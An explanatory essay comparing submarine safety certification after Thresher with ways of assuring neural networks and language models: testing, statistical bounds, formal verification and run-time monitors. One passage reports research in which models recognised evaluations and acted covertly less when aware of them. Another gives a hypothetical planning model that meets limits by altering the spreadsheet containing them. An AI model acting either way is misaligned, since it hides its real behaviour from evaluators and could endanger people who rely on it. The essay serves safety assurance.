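Engineers don't have complete lists of the ways physical systems can fail either. On 18 December 1995, an electrical fault shut down a reactor at the South Texas Project nuclear power station. All 57 control rods, which stop the chain reaction, should have dropped fully into the core, but three stopped less than three inches short. The rods had passed their drop test after the last refuelling.

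*Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety* (Wortman and Kee, 2022) describes how investigators found that fuel assemblies of a new design had become prone to buckling after exposure to radiation, a problem nobody had recognised in reactors of this type. The designers had left a safety margin, so the rods could still control the reactor and the problem did no harm.

Wortman and Kee conclude that nobody can assign a probability to an undiscovered failure mode. A calculation that leaves such modes out will therefore make a system look safer than it is. Engineers compensate with safety margins and defence in depth, which is the use of several layers of protection in case one fails.

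Accidents can also happen when every part works as its designers intended. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson describes the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced brief false signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was expected. The software took a signal from the legs to mean that the craft had landed, as its requirements specified, and shut down the engines too early. Neither the legs nor the software had failed, so making either more reliable would not have saved the spacecraft. Leveson argues that such accidents are becoming more common as systems become more complex.

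Three Mile Island shows that a reactor able to survive a severe accident may not survive a milder one. The plant had been shown to survive a large pipe break, but that did not establish what operators would do during a small leak. When a relief valve stuck open and caused such a leak, the emergency cooling started, but the operators misunderstood the state of the reactor and cut the cooling back. Leveson cites the accident as a case in which operators got into trouble by following their training.

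According to the Navy's account, the loss of Thresher also depended on how several problems combined. Shutting down a reactor is normally a safe response to an electrical fault, but not on a flooding submarine that needs propulsion to surface. Separate fault lists for each part could have included all of these problems without showing how dangerous they were together.

Learned systems can also have accidents of this kind. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system's label for her kept changing between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", and the tracking software never established where she was going. Uber's method of combining the sensors was particularly poor, and engineers now have better ones. But the accident would have been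 hard to predict from a list of wrong labels alone, because the danger came from how the changing labels affected the tracking.

### A difference of kind or degree?

Neither list is complete, so they differ partly in degree. The list for neural networks may also improve with experience, as the one for steam boilers did. Leveson writes that high-pressure boilers often exploded in the first half of the nineteenth century, when engineers knew little about how pressure built up or how corrosion weakened the metal. They did not understand steam generation until well after the middle of the century.

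But engineers can protect hulls and reactors against some failures they have missed by adding a safety margin. At South Texas, the rods had more than enough power to control the reactor, and this margin covered a fault that nobody had foreseen. A thicker hull can likewise protect against several causes of weakness, including some that are not on the list. Nobody has found an equivalent for neural networks in general. Raising a classifier's accuracy from 97 to 99 per cent on test images does not give it a similar margin for unfamiliar inputs. Researchers may find such a margin one day, which would turn this difference of kind into one of degree.

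Engineers can build a margin around the network. A reactor designer assumes that a pipe has broken without listing the reasons, and the boat's designers can likewise assume a wrong label without knowing which images would cause it. With 40 vessel types there are 40 × 39 = 1,560 ways to mistake one type for another, and many of them would have the same effect. The designers can assume that each mistake happens at the worst possible moment and check whether the boat still behaves safely. They should also check what happens when the label keeps changing, as it did in the Uber accident.

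The same approach could work for the planning model if its output were equally narrow, such as a choice between twelve surveyed routes. But if the model can write any plan at all, nobody can examine every possible wrong answer.

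## Objective quality evidence and what tests of a network show

A list of failure modes gives engineers something to look for, but it does not show whether a particular valve is sound. To certify the valve, the Navy wants objective quality evidence, which *Engineering a Safer World* defines as a statement of fact about the quality of a product or service. The statement can be in numbers or words, but it must be based on an observation, measurement or test, and someone else must be able to verify it.

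### The records that count

Sullivan gave Congress a list of such records, including weld forms, mechanical assembly records and work documents with recorded data. The list also includes forms from non-destructive tests, which look for flaws without damaging the part, for example by X-ray, and from hydrostatic tests, in which workers fill a system with water and raise the pressure. The worker signs to certify that the work met the requirements. Waivers and deviations count too, so a complete file may show that a part departs from the standard and that someone with the authority to accept it did so.

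Each record depends on others. A welder must qualify in the specific procedure the job requires, and the yard must calibrate its pressure gauges and torque wrenches. NASA describes audits in which inspectors pick one critical component and ask who installed it, who inspected it, who witnessed the test and where to find the toughness data for that batch of metal. People independent of the work review the evidence, and the Navy keeps it for the life of the boat.

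Sullivan made clear that the Navy will not certify a part that lacks this evidence, no matter how skilled the worker or how good the work. If the same worker installs two identical valves, both pass their pressure tests, and the yard loses the form for one, the Navy can certify only the other, even though both would keep the sea out equally well.

The rule will sometimes make a yard repeat good work. It is justified partly by the loss of Thresher, after which investigators found that the records of work on the boat, and of its critical materials and processes, were incomplete or missing. Without records, nobody can separate the good parts from the bad ones. A yard that accepts a trusted worker's word instead will also accept it when he has made a mistake.

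Such records show that a boat meets the standard, but they don't show that the standard is sufficient. Electric Boat, which builds submarines for the Navy, tells its employees that when it certifies a ship, the company guarantees in writing that the ship's material condition complies with the authorised design and meets all requirements.

### Why SUBSAFE does not certify on probabilities

SUBSAFE does not use probability estimates for certification, such as a claim that the chance of a system flooding the boat on a given dive is one in a million. According to *Engineering a Safer World*, this is because nobody can usually verify them. A reviewer can check the arithmetic, but the Navy would need millions of dives to check the answer against experience.

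The civilian nuclear industry faced the same obstacle but relied more on calculation. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, explains that the industry had to convince regulators and the public that its plants were safe, and that measuring safety by experience takes orders of magnitude longer than the pace of technological development allows. A reactor accident requires a disturbance, a protection system that fails and barriers that fail. Analysts assume that these events are independent because they involve different physical principles, and this assumption lets them calculate a very low probability of an accident. In the simple fault tree for a flooding submarine, the same assumption made the answer wrong by a factor of 5,000.

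The Navy does make some use of probabilities. NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003) found that Naval Reactors relied mainly on tests and on deterministic analysis, which checks whether the design survives a fixed set of conditions. But the reactor safety analysis also assessed how likely various failures were before working out their effects on the public. Touzet and colleagues claim more broadly that every industry they compared, including submarines, combines deterministic guarantees with probabilistic assessment. And when an engineer asks to depart from a SUBSAFE standard, a technical authority must judge whether the risk is acceptable.

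These accounts are consistent if the Navy uses likelihoods to decide what to worry about, but not as evidence that a particular boat meets the standard. That reading seems right, though none of the sources says so in quite those terms.

SUBSAFE also uses sampling. For certain components, the yard tests representative samples to destruction and infers that the untested ones are sound. Unlike a risk estimate, this inference is based on observed failures and the recorded loads at which the samples broke.

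### What 145 joints could show

Thresher's silver-brazed joints illustrate how much an engineer can learn from a sample. Inspectors examined 145 of them and found about 20, or 14 per cent, below standard.

A different 145 would have given a somewhat different count, and the usual formula for a 95 per cent interval shows how different. With a sample share *p* of 20/145, or 0.138, it gives

*p* ± 1.96 √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] = 0.138 ± 1.96 √(0.138 × 0.862 / 145) ≈ 0.138 ± 0.056.

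So the true share of bad joints was plausibly between 8 and 19 per cent, or roughly 250 to 580 of the boat's 3,000. Sullivan's estimate of more than 400 is near the middle of that range.

This interval accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, and the inspectors probably didn't pick joints at random. The yard inspected only what it could without delaying the ship, which suggests that the inspectors favoured joints they could reach easily. If those joints had been easy to braze, the harder-to-reach ones were probably worse and the true number of bad joints was higher. If the inspectors started with joints they suspected, the true number was lower.

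None of this mattered much for the decision to sail, because even 250 substandard joints are far too many on a boat where one failed joint can flood the engine room. Thresher had already made more than forty dives to test depth, so a substandard joint was not necessarily about to burst, but 20 of them in the sample were enough to show that the boat did not meet its standard.

The inference from 145 joints to 3,000 is reasonable because the joints were alike. Workers made them by one process to one standard, and inspectors used ultrasound to examine the bond that holds a joint together. Their number was also fixed, so the yard could have checked the estimate by inspecting the other 2,855.

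Evidence about a hull can hold up under conditions that nobody tested. The builders of USS San Francisco had verified the hull's strength for ordinary diving, and that strength was still there when the boat ran head-on into an underwater mountain in January 2005. One of the crew died and the bow was badly damaged. But according to *Engineering a Safer World*, the pressure hull did not breach, the emergency system for blowing the ballast tanks worked, and the boat surfaced and returned to port under its own power. People in SUBSAFE credit the discipline and record-keeping behind the boat's construction and maintenance. One collision can't establish that, since nobody knows how an uncertified boat would have fared.

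### What a test score is evidence of

Suppose the vessel classifier's engineers report that version 12 of the network gave the recorded label for 9,700 of 10,000 stored photographs. This is a statement of fact based on a test, and anyone with the network and the photographs can verify it, so it meets the Navy's definition of objective quality evidence.

Test results for a classifier are easier to reproduce than most evidence about metal. An inspector can't break the same test piece twice, but a second team can repeat the classifier's whole test in an afternoon and should get the same labels, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding on different computers.

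The score depends on the labels, as a pressure test depends on its gauge. If people mislabelled 1 per cent of the photographs, a perfect classifier would score 99 per cent, and a classifier that had learned the labellers' mistakes could score higher. A yard calibrates its gauges against a reference. The equivalent for labels would be to have a second group label a random sample of the photographs without seeing the first group's answers, and to record how often the two groups disagree.

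The number of photographs can also mislead. Ten thousand pictures might be frames from videos of 50 vessels, 200 frames of each. If the classifier misreads a vessel in one frame, it will probably misread it in the next. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of cases by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of frames per vessel and *ρ* is the correlation between errors on frames of the same vessel. With 200 frames and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is about 100, so the 10,000 photographs carry about as much information as 100 independent ones. The margin around the 97 per cent grows from about 0.3 points either way to more than 3.

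The score is still true of the 10,000 photographs, but it doesn't by itself support a forecast, such as that the classifier will correctly classify 97 per cent of the vessels it meets in the Baltic next winter. Statistics would support that forecast, as it does the estimate for Thresher's joints, if the engineers had drawn the photographs at random from all the encounters the forecast covers. They can't do that, because those encounters haven't happened yet. They have photographs from earlier voyages, perhaps off another coast, and have to argue that the differences don't matter.

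Metallurgy supplies that argument for the joints, but engineers have very little basis for making it about the network, because they have no theory of which differences between photographs cause errors. Touzet and colleagues likewise argue that observing an advanced AI model in the laboratory is unlikely to give certainty about what it will do elsewhere.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the engineers do have a fair sample, and the classifier makes no mistakes on it at all. They still can't conclude that the error rate is zero. If the true chance of an error on each trial is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials in a row without an error is

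(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The largest error rate that remains plausible is the one that would produce such a clean run only 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If all 145 of Thresher's tested joints had passed, this bound would have been about 2 per cent, so about 60 of the 3,000 joints could still have been bad. Finding 20 bad joints showed that the boat did not meet its standard, but finding none would have been much weaker evidence that it did.

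For the classifier, each trial should be a separate encounter with a vessel. If the boat meets one every ten minutes, day and night, collecting the trials takes this long:

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free encounters needed | Time at sea for one boat |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 300 | About 2 days |
| One in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 3 weeks |
| One in 100,000 | 300,000 | Nearly 6 years |
| One in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | About 57 years |

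If the network makes one error during testing, the upper bound on the error rate rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the engineers need over 50% more trials to support the same claim. If they retrain the network to remove the error, they have a different network, and strictly speaking they must start counting trials again from zero.

Testing can support the error rates in the upper half of the table, and those rates may be low enough. If conventional software keeps the boat 500 metres from everything, an error rate of one in 1,000 might be acceptable, and a few weeks of varied encounters could provide the evidence for it. Testing becomes impractical for the rates in the lower half, as computer scientists knew long before neural networks were proposed for warships.

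Ricky Butler and George Finelli set out the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The usual target for an airliner is at most about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule above, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 340 years. Butler and Finelli also considered running several separately written programs and taking a vote on their outputs. The calculated failure rate is then tiny, but the calculation assumes that the programs fail independently, and nobody can establish that to the required precision without equally long tests.

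Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Start with no opinion about the failure rate *λ*, so that every value is equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the plausibility of each rate is proportional to e^(−*λt*), and the chance of surviving another *s* hours is the average of e^(−*λs*) over those rates:

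∫ e^(−*λ*(*t* + *s*)) d*λ* ÷ ∫ e^(−*λt*) d*λ* = *t*/(*t* + *s*).

A system that has run for a year without failing has, on this evidence alone, an even chance of getting through the next year without failing. To be 99.9 per cent sure that it will get through a 1,000-hour deployment, the tester would need 999,000 failure-free hours beforehand, or about 114 years.

Engineers usually have some opinion of a program before they test it, because they know something about how it was built and how similar programs have behaved. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that this knowledge can justify more confidence, but they did not think it could close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

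These limits apply to conventional software and networks alike, and in principle to submarines. No navy has shown by repeated dives that a hull fails on fewer than one dive in a million. SUBSAFE does not need that evidence, because it certifies compliance with a standard, and physics connects that standard to safety. The classifier has no such standard for its inner workings, so its requirement has to be an error rate, which someone must then support with trials.

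A bound obtained this way is better supported than the estimates that SUBSAFE excludes, because it starts from trials that people observed and recorded, and another team can repeat the count. The Navy could reasonably accept the count as objective quality evidence. The bound, however, is an inference from the count, and it is no stronger than the argument that the trials resemble the work the network will do.

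### When an enemy picks the trials

The 3/*n* rule assumes that future encounters will come from the same mixture of conditions as the test, but an enemy can change that mixture. Suppose the classifier errs on one encounter in 100,000 because it mistakes a patrol craft with a rare combination of paint and deck cargo for a trawler. In ordinary traffic the boat might go for years without meeting that combination. An enemy who discovers it, perhaps by experimenting on a captured boat, can give every patrol craft that combination. The error rate on those craft could then approach 100 per cent, even though the same network completed the 300,000 trials without error.

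More trials on ordinary traffic would not show how the network performs against an enemy, because they measure its average error rate on ordinary traffic. Testers can instead search, as an enemy would, for inputs that fool the network. These searches are well worth doing, but when one finds nothing, that result depends on the searchers' skill, and no formula can turn it into a bound on what a cleverer opponent could do.

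Seawater presses on every joint in a submarine at once, so it exposes the weakest one. A shipyard can do the same beforehand with a hydrostatic test, which loads every joint in a system together. If the system holds, the weakest joint has held. Testers have no equivalent for a network, because they cannot show it every possible picture at once.

### When the system recognises a test

A pipe joint behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present, but testers can no longer assume this of language models. For *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, put models into situations that gave them an incentive to break rules covertly, for instance by withholding information from their users. They then read the reasoning that the models wrote before acting. In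 some cases the models wrote that the situation was probably a test. The share of cases with such remarks rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over one experimental training run.

The remarks matter because the experimenters also found evidence that being aware of the evaluation made models act covertly less often than when they were unaware of it.

How far this might distort a result depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose the planning model would do something seriously wrong in one real task out of 100, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, the testers will see on average about 0.8 failures in 100 trials instead of 1, a smaller error than many others in the process. If it recognises all of them, the testers will see no failures however many trials they run, and the 3/*n* rule will give them a reassuring bound that is worthless as evidence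 of how the model behaves in real tasks.

The 20.6 per cent would not by itself invalidate a test, but the rise is a reason for concern. The true distortion could be larger than a fifth, because the most artificial scenarios are often the ones that testers build to provoke serious misconduct. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so counting remarks can give too low a figure.

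Conventional software can also behave differently under test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced exhaust pollution while they ran. Engineers had written that software deliberately, and investigators could look for the rule. In the experiments by Apollo Research and OpenAI, nobody had written a rule for recognising tests.

A headquarters could make its tests harder to recognise by building them from old staff requests, with the real file names and typing errors, and mixing them into ordinary work. It would then have to ensure that no officer acted on the answer to a planted request. The problem is milder for the vessel classifier, which writes no reasoning and has no plan to conceal, but it could still do better on test photographs than on others because the test photographs all came from one camera.

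### When the score depends on the scoring

Inspectors of brazed joints had a written standard before they began ultrasonic testing. When a language model does open-ended work, testers often have to decide afterward what counts as success, and that decision can greatly change the result.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes about half the time. Length here means the time the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR's figure for a single model was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the results. A shipyard could not work with a gauge whose readings varied this much from one user to another.

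The scoring rule can change a test result. Suppose testers give the planning model 100 supply problems. It solves 60 properly, fails 10, and in the remaining 30 meets the limits by altering the spreadsheet that contains them. If the testers count those 30 as successes, the score is 90 per cent. If they count them as failures, it is 60 per cent, and if they discard them as invalid, it is 60 out of 70, or about 86 per cent. All three scores are accurate, but an officer who sees only one will not know that the testers could have scored the runs differently.

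For the headquarters, the right choice is fairly clear, because a plan that relies on an altered limit could send a truck over a bridge that cannot carry it. The testers should therefore write down before the run that such a plan counts as a failure. They won't foresee every case, so they should also keep the full transcripts. Someone else could then apply a different rule later and see how much the score changes.

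### A test record that someone else could check

A test record can't establish how a network will behave in untested cases. But many AI test results also lack items that the Navy would require on a weld form, and developers could supply most of them now.

The record should identify exactly what the testers tested. For a network, this means the file of weights, the software around it, any standing instructions and the settings. A cryptographic hash can identify each of them. It is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. *Engineering a Safer World* describes a 1999 rocket launch for which somebody entered a constant in the guidance file as −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. The rocket lost control of its roll and left an $800 million military satellite in a useless orbit. A network may contain billions of numbers, and nobody would spot a wrong one by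 reading them.

This requirement is easy to meet for a classifier that the Navy keeps on its own computers, but harder for a planning model that a company hosts and updates when it likes. Unless the contract fixes the version, the headquarters may be using a different model from the one it tested, under the same name.

The testers should also keep the photographs, labels, outputs and scoring rule for as long as the system is in use, as the Navy does with its records for a boat. If the boat mistakes a ferry for a warship, investigators will want to know whether the test set contained any ferries. But the developers must not train on the retained photographs, or the next score will partly measure memorization. A new version therefore needs to be tested on new photographs as well as the old ones.

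People who did not build the network should then repeat the run. A rerun can expose a wrong file, a scoring mistake or a fabricated result, but it can't correct a poor choice of photographs. If all the photographs were taken in clear weather, repeating the test won't show how the network performs in fog, however many teams repeat it. So the record also has to state the operating domain, how the testers chose the cases within it, and how many of those cases were independent.

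With all this evidence, an official could sign a statement such as: "The network with this hash correctly labelled the vessels in 3,000 separate encounters, chosen at random from those recorded off this coast between April and September, in daylight and in waves below 2.5 metres, when nobody is known to have been trying to deceive it." A navy could use that statement to decide whether to send the boat on peacetime patrols along the same coast the following summer. It could not rely on the statement in the same way during a war, when it would have to assume that somebody was trying to deceive the network.

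## Mathematical proof and conventional safeguards around a network

A test covers only the inputs someone tried, and an enemy will look for the others. To get a firmer guarantee, engineers can either prove a property of the network that holds for every input in some region, or accept that the network may do anything and build conventional safeguards that limit the consequences.

### What a proof covers

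Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. For a neural network, the property is usually that the output stays within a certain set for every input in a certain region.

Take a network of two units that sets the unmanned boat's speed. Its only input is *d*, the distance to the nearest vessel in hundreds of metres, and its output is a speed in knots:

*h*₁ = max(0, *d* − 5)

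*h*₂ = max(0, *d* − 8)

speed = 2 + 2*h*₁ − 2*h*₂

Suppose the engineers want to prove that the speed never exceeds 10 knots when the nearest vessel is between 500 and 1,000 metres away (*d* between 5 and 10).

A quick method tracks the range of each quantity separately. Here *h*₁ lies between 0 and 5, and *h*₂ lies between 0 and 2. Combining the largest *h*₁ with the smallest *h*₂ gives an upper bound on the speed of 2 + 2 × 5 − 2 × 0 = 12 knots. This is over the limit, so the method cannot prove that the boat stays within it. But the boat would never reach 12 knots, because *h*₁ is 5 only when *d* is 10, and at that distance *h*₂ is 2.

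An exact method divides the problem into cases, according to which units give more than zero. Up to 800 metres *h*₂ is zero, and the speed is 2 + 2(*d* − 5), which rises from 2 knots to 8. Beyond 800 metres both units are active, and the speed is

2 + 2(*d* − 5) − 2(*d* − 8) = 8.

The engineers therefore know that the speed never exceeds 8 knots at any distance in the range, including distances they would never have tested.

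Proving properties of a network is hard because there can be so many cases to check. If each unit can be active or inactive, two units give at most four combinations, and 300 give at most 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of these never occur, and good software can rule out large groups of them at once, but no known method is fast for every network.

### Collision avoidance for aircraft

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that this kind of problem is NP-complete, so the time every known method takes can grow extremely fast as the network gets larger. They also wrote a program that worked on some networks of useful size.

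The test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of about two gigabytes. This was too big for the aircraft's computers, so engineers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Each network had 300 units in six layers. It took in the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, along with both aircraft's speeds, and scored five options, which were "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

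Katz and colleagues examined ten properties. One was that a network would not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching. They proved this for all 42 networks to which it applied. Another property failed, and the program produced an example of a situation in which the network gave wrong advice. This is useful because engineers can inspect the example and retrain the network. The program ran out of time on one further property, and some of the successful proofs took more than a day.

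The tools have since improved a great deal. Researchers have compared them every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Eight teams entered in 2025, and α,β-CROWN won for the fifth year in a row. It combines a refined form of the quick range-tracking method with division into cases. The best tools now settle nearly all the ACAS Xu problems within a couple of minutes each, and the competition includes image classifiers with millions of weights.

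Size is still an obstacle. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, explain that formal methods are hard to scale because the number of possible states grows so quickly. A language model for military planning is far larger than the networks in the competition. Even if a tool could handle it, somebody would still have to define a bad plan mathematically.

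Most proofs about neural networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used this difference to construct images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had declared it safe against them. Engineers can fix this by accounting for rounding in the proof, though verification then takes longer.

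### Why a proof about pixels is not a proof about ships

ACAS Xu suits formal verification unusually well because its five inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can express "another aircraft is ahead and approaching" as a range for each input. Nobody can express "the picture shows a warship" as ranges for the 150,528 brightness values that the vessel classifier receives.

For image classifiers, researchers usually prove that the label of one photograph stays the same however its pixel values change within a small limit, say two steps up or down on a scale of 256. Such a proof rules out every adversarial example within that limit.

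Each value can take five settings, so the proof covers 5^150,528 images, or about 10^105,000, far more than any test could check. But to a person they all look like the same photograph. If the camera moves slightly, so that the edge of a dark hull covers what was bright water, some values may change by 100 steps, and the new picture is outside the region the proof covers. A picture of the same ship ten minutes later is also outside it. The stickers that fooled the road-sign classifier would have been outside it too, because they changed a small part of the image by a large amount.

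The proof also does not check whether the network's label is correct. If the network labels a patrol craft as a trawler in the original photograph, the engineers will have proved that it makes the same mistake on 10^105,000 images. Even if they check the labels and repeat the proof for all 10,000 pictures in the test set, they will not know how the network will label a vessel photographed next winter off another coast.

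Mathematical proof could still be very useful for a small part of the boat's software. If a small network sets the speed or the rudder from measured distances, engineers could prove limits on its output, much as they did for ACAS Xu. The result would be close to a hull calculation, provided that the radar measured the distances correctly.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to extend proofs from the network to its effects on the world. David Dalrymple and colleagues call this approach "guaranteed safe AI" and describe its three components in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the system's actions change its surroundings. A verifier supplies a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that holds if the world model is accurate.

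The specification for the unmanned boat might forbid it to steer within 500 metres of another vessel. The world model would include the boat's turning circle, the waves, radar errors and how fast other vessels can move. Naval architects know a good deal about all of these, so a useful proof seems possible.

Touzet and colleagues think such designs are urgently needed because current AI models are too opaque to support the firm guarantees that other dangerous industries give about the worst events.

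Bloomfield and Rushby object that the proposal explicitly covers only three of the eight steps by which engineers develop critical systems: modelling the environment, setting safety requirements and verification. The missing steps include finding the hazards, checking that the requirements deal with them, and making the overall argument that the finished system is safe. They consider these the most difficult steps and the most likely to fail. They allow that the proposal may include the missing steps implicitly, but they want engineers to give each one explicit attention.

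Supporters of the proposal could accept this objection and add the missing steps. The objection still shows where a guaranteed system would be most likely to fail. Suppose engineers had used a model that assumed dry air to prove that Thresher's compressed air could empty its ballast tanks at test depth. The proof could have been correct in every line, but the pipes would still have iced up because the real air contained moisture.

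For a military system, the world model would also have to include the enemy. A model of ship movements can allow for a hostile captain by assuming that he may turn and accelerate in any way his ship permits. But a proof that the boat never mistakes a patrol craft for a trawler would need a model of every disguise a crew could devise, and nobody knows how to write one. Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative, which is fair for identifying vessels but perhaps too harsh for proving that a boat keeps its distance from them.

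### Letting the network propose and a checker decide

The alternative is to leave the network unproven and restrict its effects. A run-time monitor does this with a simple program that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Lui Sha described the general design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complicated controller runs the system as long as it keeps the system in a state from which a simple, reliable controller could recover it.

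On the unmanned boat, the network might propose a speed and a heading once a second. Before the boat acts on each proposal, the checker would take the positions of nearby vessels from the radar. It would then calculate whether the boat could follow the proposal for one more second, take evasive action, and still avoid coming within 500 metres of them. If so, the checker would pass the proposal to the engine and rudder. Otherwise it would discard the proposal, and a conventional fallback program would take over the steering.

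The checker has to act well before the boat reaches the limit. Suppose the boat is heading straight for another vessel, both are moving at 10 metres per second, and the fallback is to stop. If the boat can lose half a metre per second of speed every second, it needs 20 seconds to stop and travels 100 metres in that time. The other vessel covers 200 metres. Another 20 metres disappear during the one-second delay at the start. The checker must therefore step in when the vessels are

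500 + 20 + 100 + 200 = 820 metres

apart.

Even after the boat stops, the other vessel may keep coming and soon be closer than 500 metres. Turning away would be a better fallback, but a faster vessel could still catch up. So no monitor can guarantee that the boat stays at least 500 metres from every vessel. A monitor can guarantee something narrower, such as that the boat never steers towards a vessel inside that distance. Engineers often discover that a requirement is impossible when they try to write the check for it, which is a good reason to write the check early.

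The US Air Force has used this kind of protection with learned flight software. The X-62A is a modified F-16 fighter that experimental software can fly. In 2023, programs trained by machine learning flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, under a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. If the X-62A exceeds preset limits, automatic safety trips disconnect the experimental software and return control to a pilot on board. DARPA announced in 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

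The arrangement let the Air Force fly software that it could not have certified without a safeguard. But dogfights in which the pilots did not intervene are better evidence about the software than about the safeguard. To learn whether a safeguard works, testers have to trigger it by feeding it bad proposals near the limits. The X-62A also had a trained pilot to take over and an opponent who was following the rules of an exercise, neither of which an unmanned boat would have in wartime.

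### What a checker can check

Monitors work best when the limit is a number that an ordinary instrument can measure. A few lines of code can compare a boat's speed with a maximum. On an unmanned submarine, a monitor can read the depth from a pressure gauge and empty a ballast tank if the submarine goes too deep. A monitor can also check a vessel's position against a map of permitted waters, but an enemy can jam or fake satellite navigation signals, so the monitor needs a second source for the position and a margin for that source's errors.

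In each case the checker works the same way regardless of why the network made its proposal. It stops a boat that is leaving its permitted area whether the cause is a strange image, bad training data or an attack.

A label has no such limit, because checking it means recognising the vessel again. The checker can still catch some contradictions. For example, it could reject the label "trawler" for a vessel that radar shows moving at 30 knots, because few trawlers can go that fast. But a patrol craft mislabelled as a trawler would pass this check at 8 knots, and an enemy who wanted to look like a trawler would slow down.

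A checker can be very effective against some of the planning model's errors and useless against others. If the model writes each route on a fixed form, a short program can take over the engineer officer's check of bridge load limits and reject any route over a weak bridge, however flawed the model's reasoning. The same program could not detect that a route leads the convoy into an ambush.

If a monitor relies on a person to take over, that person must have time to do so. A headquarters may have an hour to reconsider a route, but an aircraft crew may have only a second or two to respond.

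### How little to trust the network

Bloomfield and Rushby base their whole approach on safeguards of this kind. They distinguish three strategies for making a system dependable. Engineers can avoid faults by understanding the design so well that it contains almost none. They can tolerate faults by detecting errors and correcting them before they do harm. Or they can manage failures by making sure that the system fails safely and that people can recover. A train that stops when its signals stop working is an example of a safe failure.

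Aircraft makers rely mainly on avoiding faults. Testing can't demonstrate the very low failure rates they aim for, as Butler and Finelli showed, so they also need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that nobody can currently understand a learned system that well. They conclude that avoiding faults can't be the main strategy for AI and that engineers should instead tolerate its faults by putting guards around it. If a guard needs machine learning, a simpler guard should monitor it, and so on until the last guard is conventional software. They point out that engineers have long used similar methods for purchased software of unknown quality.

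Their approach can be expressed as a question of credit. Suppose the boat's network proposes a dangerous move once in 1,000 decisions, and the monitor misses one dangerous move in 100,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous move gets through once in

1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million

decisions. This calculation gives the network credit for being right 999 times out of 1,000. On the strictest version of Bloomfield and Rushby's view, the network gets no credit. The engineers assume that any proposal might be dangerous, and they claim only the monitor's one in 100,000.

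The stricter figure is a thousand times worse, but it is much easier to defend. It doesn't depend on the two failures being independent, which they won't be if a faulty radar feeds both the network and the monitor. It is also the right figure to use in a war, when an enemy may find an input that makes the network fail every time. And engineers can justify confidence in the monitor by reading its code as well as testing it.

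Bloomfield and Rushby still think the networks themselves need improving. Because guards often have to perceive the world, they expect the safety of most real systems to depend partly on the AI. They complain that the company and government frameworks they have seen mostly rely on weak tests and on adjusting the model, which they say "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse."

Giving the network no safety credit means assuming that any of its labels may be wrong, which limits how a navy can use it. The network can help steer the boat, but the navy still needs another source to confirm a target before the boat fires.

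In 2024 the civilian nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a set of non-binding principles. The regulators want existing nuclear safety principles to apply to AI. They would examine a use more closely if a failure would be more serious or if the AI acts with less human involvement. A program that sorts maintenance reports would get a lighter review than one that could move a control rod.

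The US Navy's own reactor practice is harder to establish. NASA (2003) left software, mechanical overrides and backups for a later discussion with Naval Reactors. The Navy's handling of software that steers a submarine is better documented.

### How the Navy certified software that steers a submarine

On the Seawolf class, computers move the rudder and the diving planes, the surfaces that make the submarine rise or dive. According to NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), the crew can disconnect the computers and return to an entirely hydraulic system. USS Virginia was the first submarine designed to rely primarily on fly-by-wire control, so the Navy had to decide how to certify the software.

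Sullivan used software as his example of SUBSAFE adapting to new technology. A Navy team examined how the software affected systems inside the SUBSAFE boundary, especially steering and diving, rather than simply applying the rules for pipes and valves to computer code. Its work produced ten rules for controlling critical functions, such as stopping a flood and blowing the ballast tanks. The overarching rule was that software must not be able to take control of the submarine away from the crew.

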